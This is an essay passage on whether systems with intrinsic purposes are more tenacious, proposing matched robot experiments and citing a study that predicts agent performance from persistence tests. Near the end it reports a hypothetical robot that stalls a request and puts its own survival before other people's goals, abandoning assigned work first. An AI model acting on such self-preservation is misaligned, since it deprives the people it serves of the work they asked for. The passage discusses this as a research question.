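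Treated as evidence, tenacity helps us recognise an intrinsic purpose only if we already know that the two go together. Suppose that 80 out of 100 systems with intrinsic purposes pass a difficult test of persistence, but only 40 out of 100 with derived purposes do. If we pick one of these 200 systems at random and it passes, the chance that its purpose is intrinsic rises from one in two to two in three. If 80 of each kind pass, the chance stays at one in two, so passing is no evidence of where the purpose came from. Someone who uses tenacity to decide which purposes are intrinsic, and then concludes that intrinsic purposes are more tenacious, is arguing in a circle.

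The expectation that systems with greater needs will persist more is most interesting if persistence is an effect of purpose, because need might then cause the greater tenacity. Testing this requires a measure of need that does not depend on persistence. One possibility is to stop a system's activity and record how quickly its parts or abilities deteriorate. A cat would deteriorate within days, while the homeostat could sit unused for years with little change. How well a system repairs itself would be a poor measure, because repair is already a form of persistence.

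### Comparing matched systems

A cat and a homeostat differ in so many ways that we could learn little about need by comparing their tenacity. A better experiment would use systems that have the same abilities but get their goals from different sources. Di Paolo describes a suitable machine in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), an imaginary robot whose skills weaken unless it practises them. But activity can make it overheat, and it also has to maintain its energy. It needs its skills to keep itself in working order.

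An experimenter could build three groups of robots with the same bodies, sensors and learning programs:

- *Self-maintaining* robots lose skills and suffer real damage if they fail to look after themselves.
- *Assigned* robots have an instruction to keep their temperature and energy within the same limits, but a technician does all their maintenance.
- *Sham* robots receive the same internal signals of damage and fading skill as the self-maintaining ones, but the technician secretly prevents any lasting harm.

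All the robots would learn to reach a charging station, and the experimenter would match them on how often they reached it across an open floor. She would then block doors, swap the robots' wheel controls and move the station further away. For each robot, she would record the largest disturbance it overcame and how long it persisted before stopping.

If the self-maintaining robots did better than the assigned ones, the reason might be need, or it might be that they had more informative signals during training. The sham robots would help separate these explanations. If they were as tenacious as the self-maintaining robots, the signals would be enough, and an engineer could give them to any machine. If they were less tenacious, a robot's real dependence on its own activity would seem to matter, provided the sham signals matched the real ones, which the experimenter would have to check.

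A researcher measuring how persistent self-maintaining robots are would have to include the ones that broke down. If 60 out of 100 robots stopped working early, the 40 survivors would look remarkably persistent only because the others had disappeared from the sample. Natural selection removes failures in the same way, which may be one reason living things seem so tenacious.

The result could also depend on the task. Di Paolo says a robot that cared about its existence might respond to a request by asking whether the job could wait until tomorrow, because it was in danger of overheating. He expects it to put its own survival before other people's goals. So if the experimenter asked the robots to carry parcels instead of finding the charging station, the self-maintaining ones might give up first. That would not count against the idea that need increases tenacity, because carrying parcels would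 be a derived purpose for all of them.

Matching the robots for ability would be difficult, because persistence may itself be partly an ability. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, a study of AI agents, treats it as one. It hypothesizes that persistence, dexterity and adaptability underlie success on long tasks, and it uses simple tests of such abilities to predict performance on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. In preliminary results, scores on a test of adaptability had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench scores, and three other simple tests had correlations above 0.8. An experimenter could use such tests to match the robots, but matching them on persistence too would remove the difference she was looking for. She would have to match them on what they can do when nothing goes wrong, and let their responses to obstacles vary. Like the proposed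 experiment, the study measures persistence separately from the final task, but it does not compare agents whose goals have different origins.
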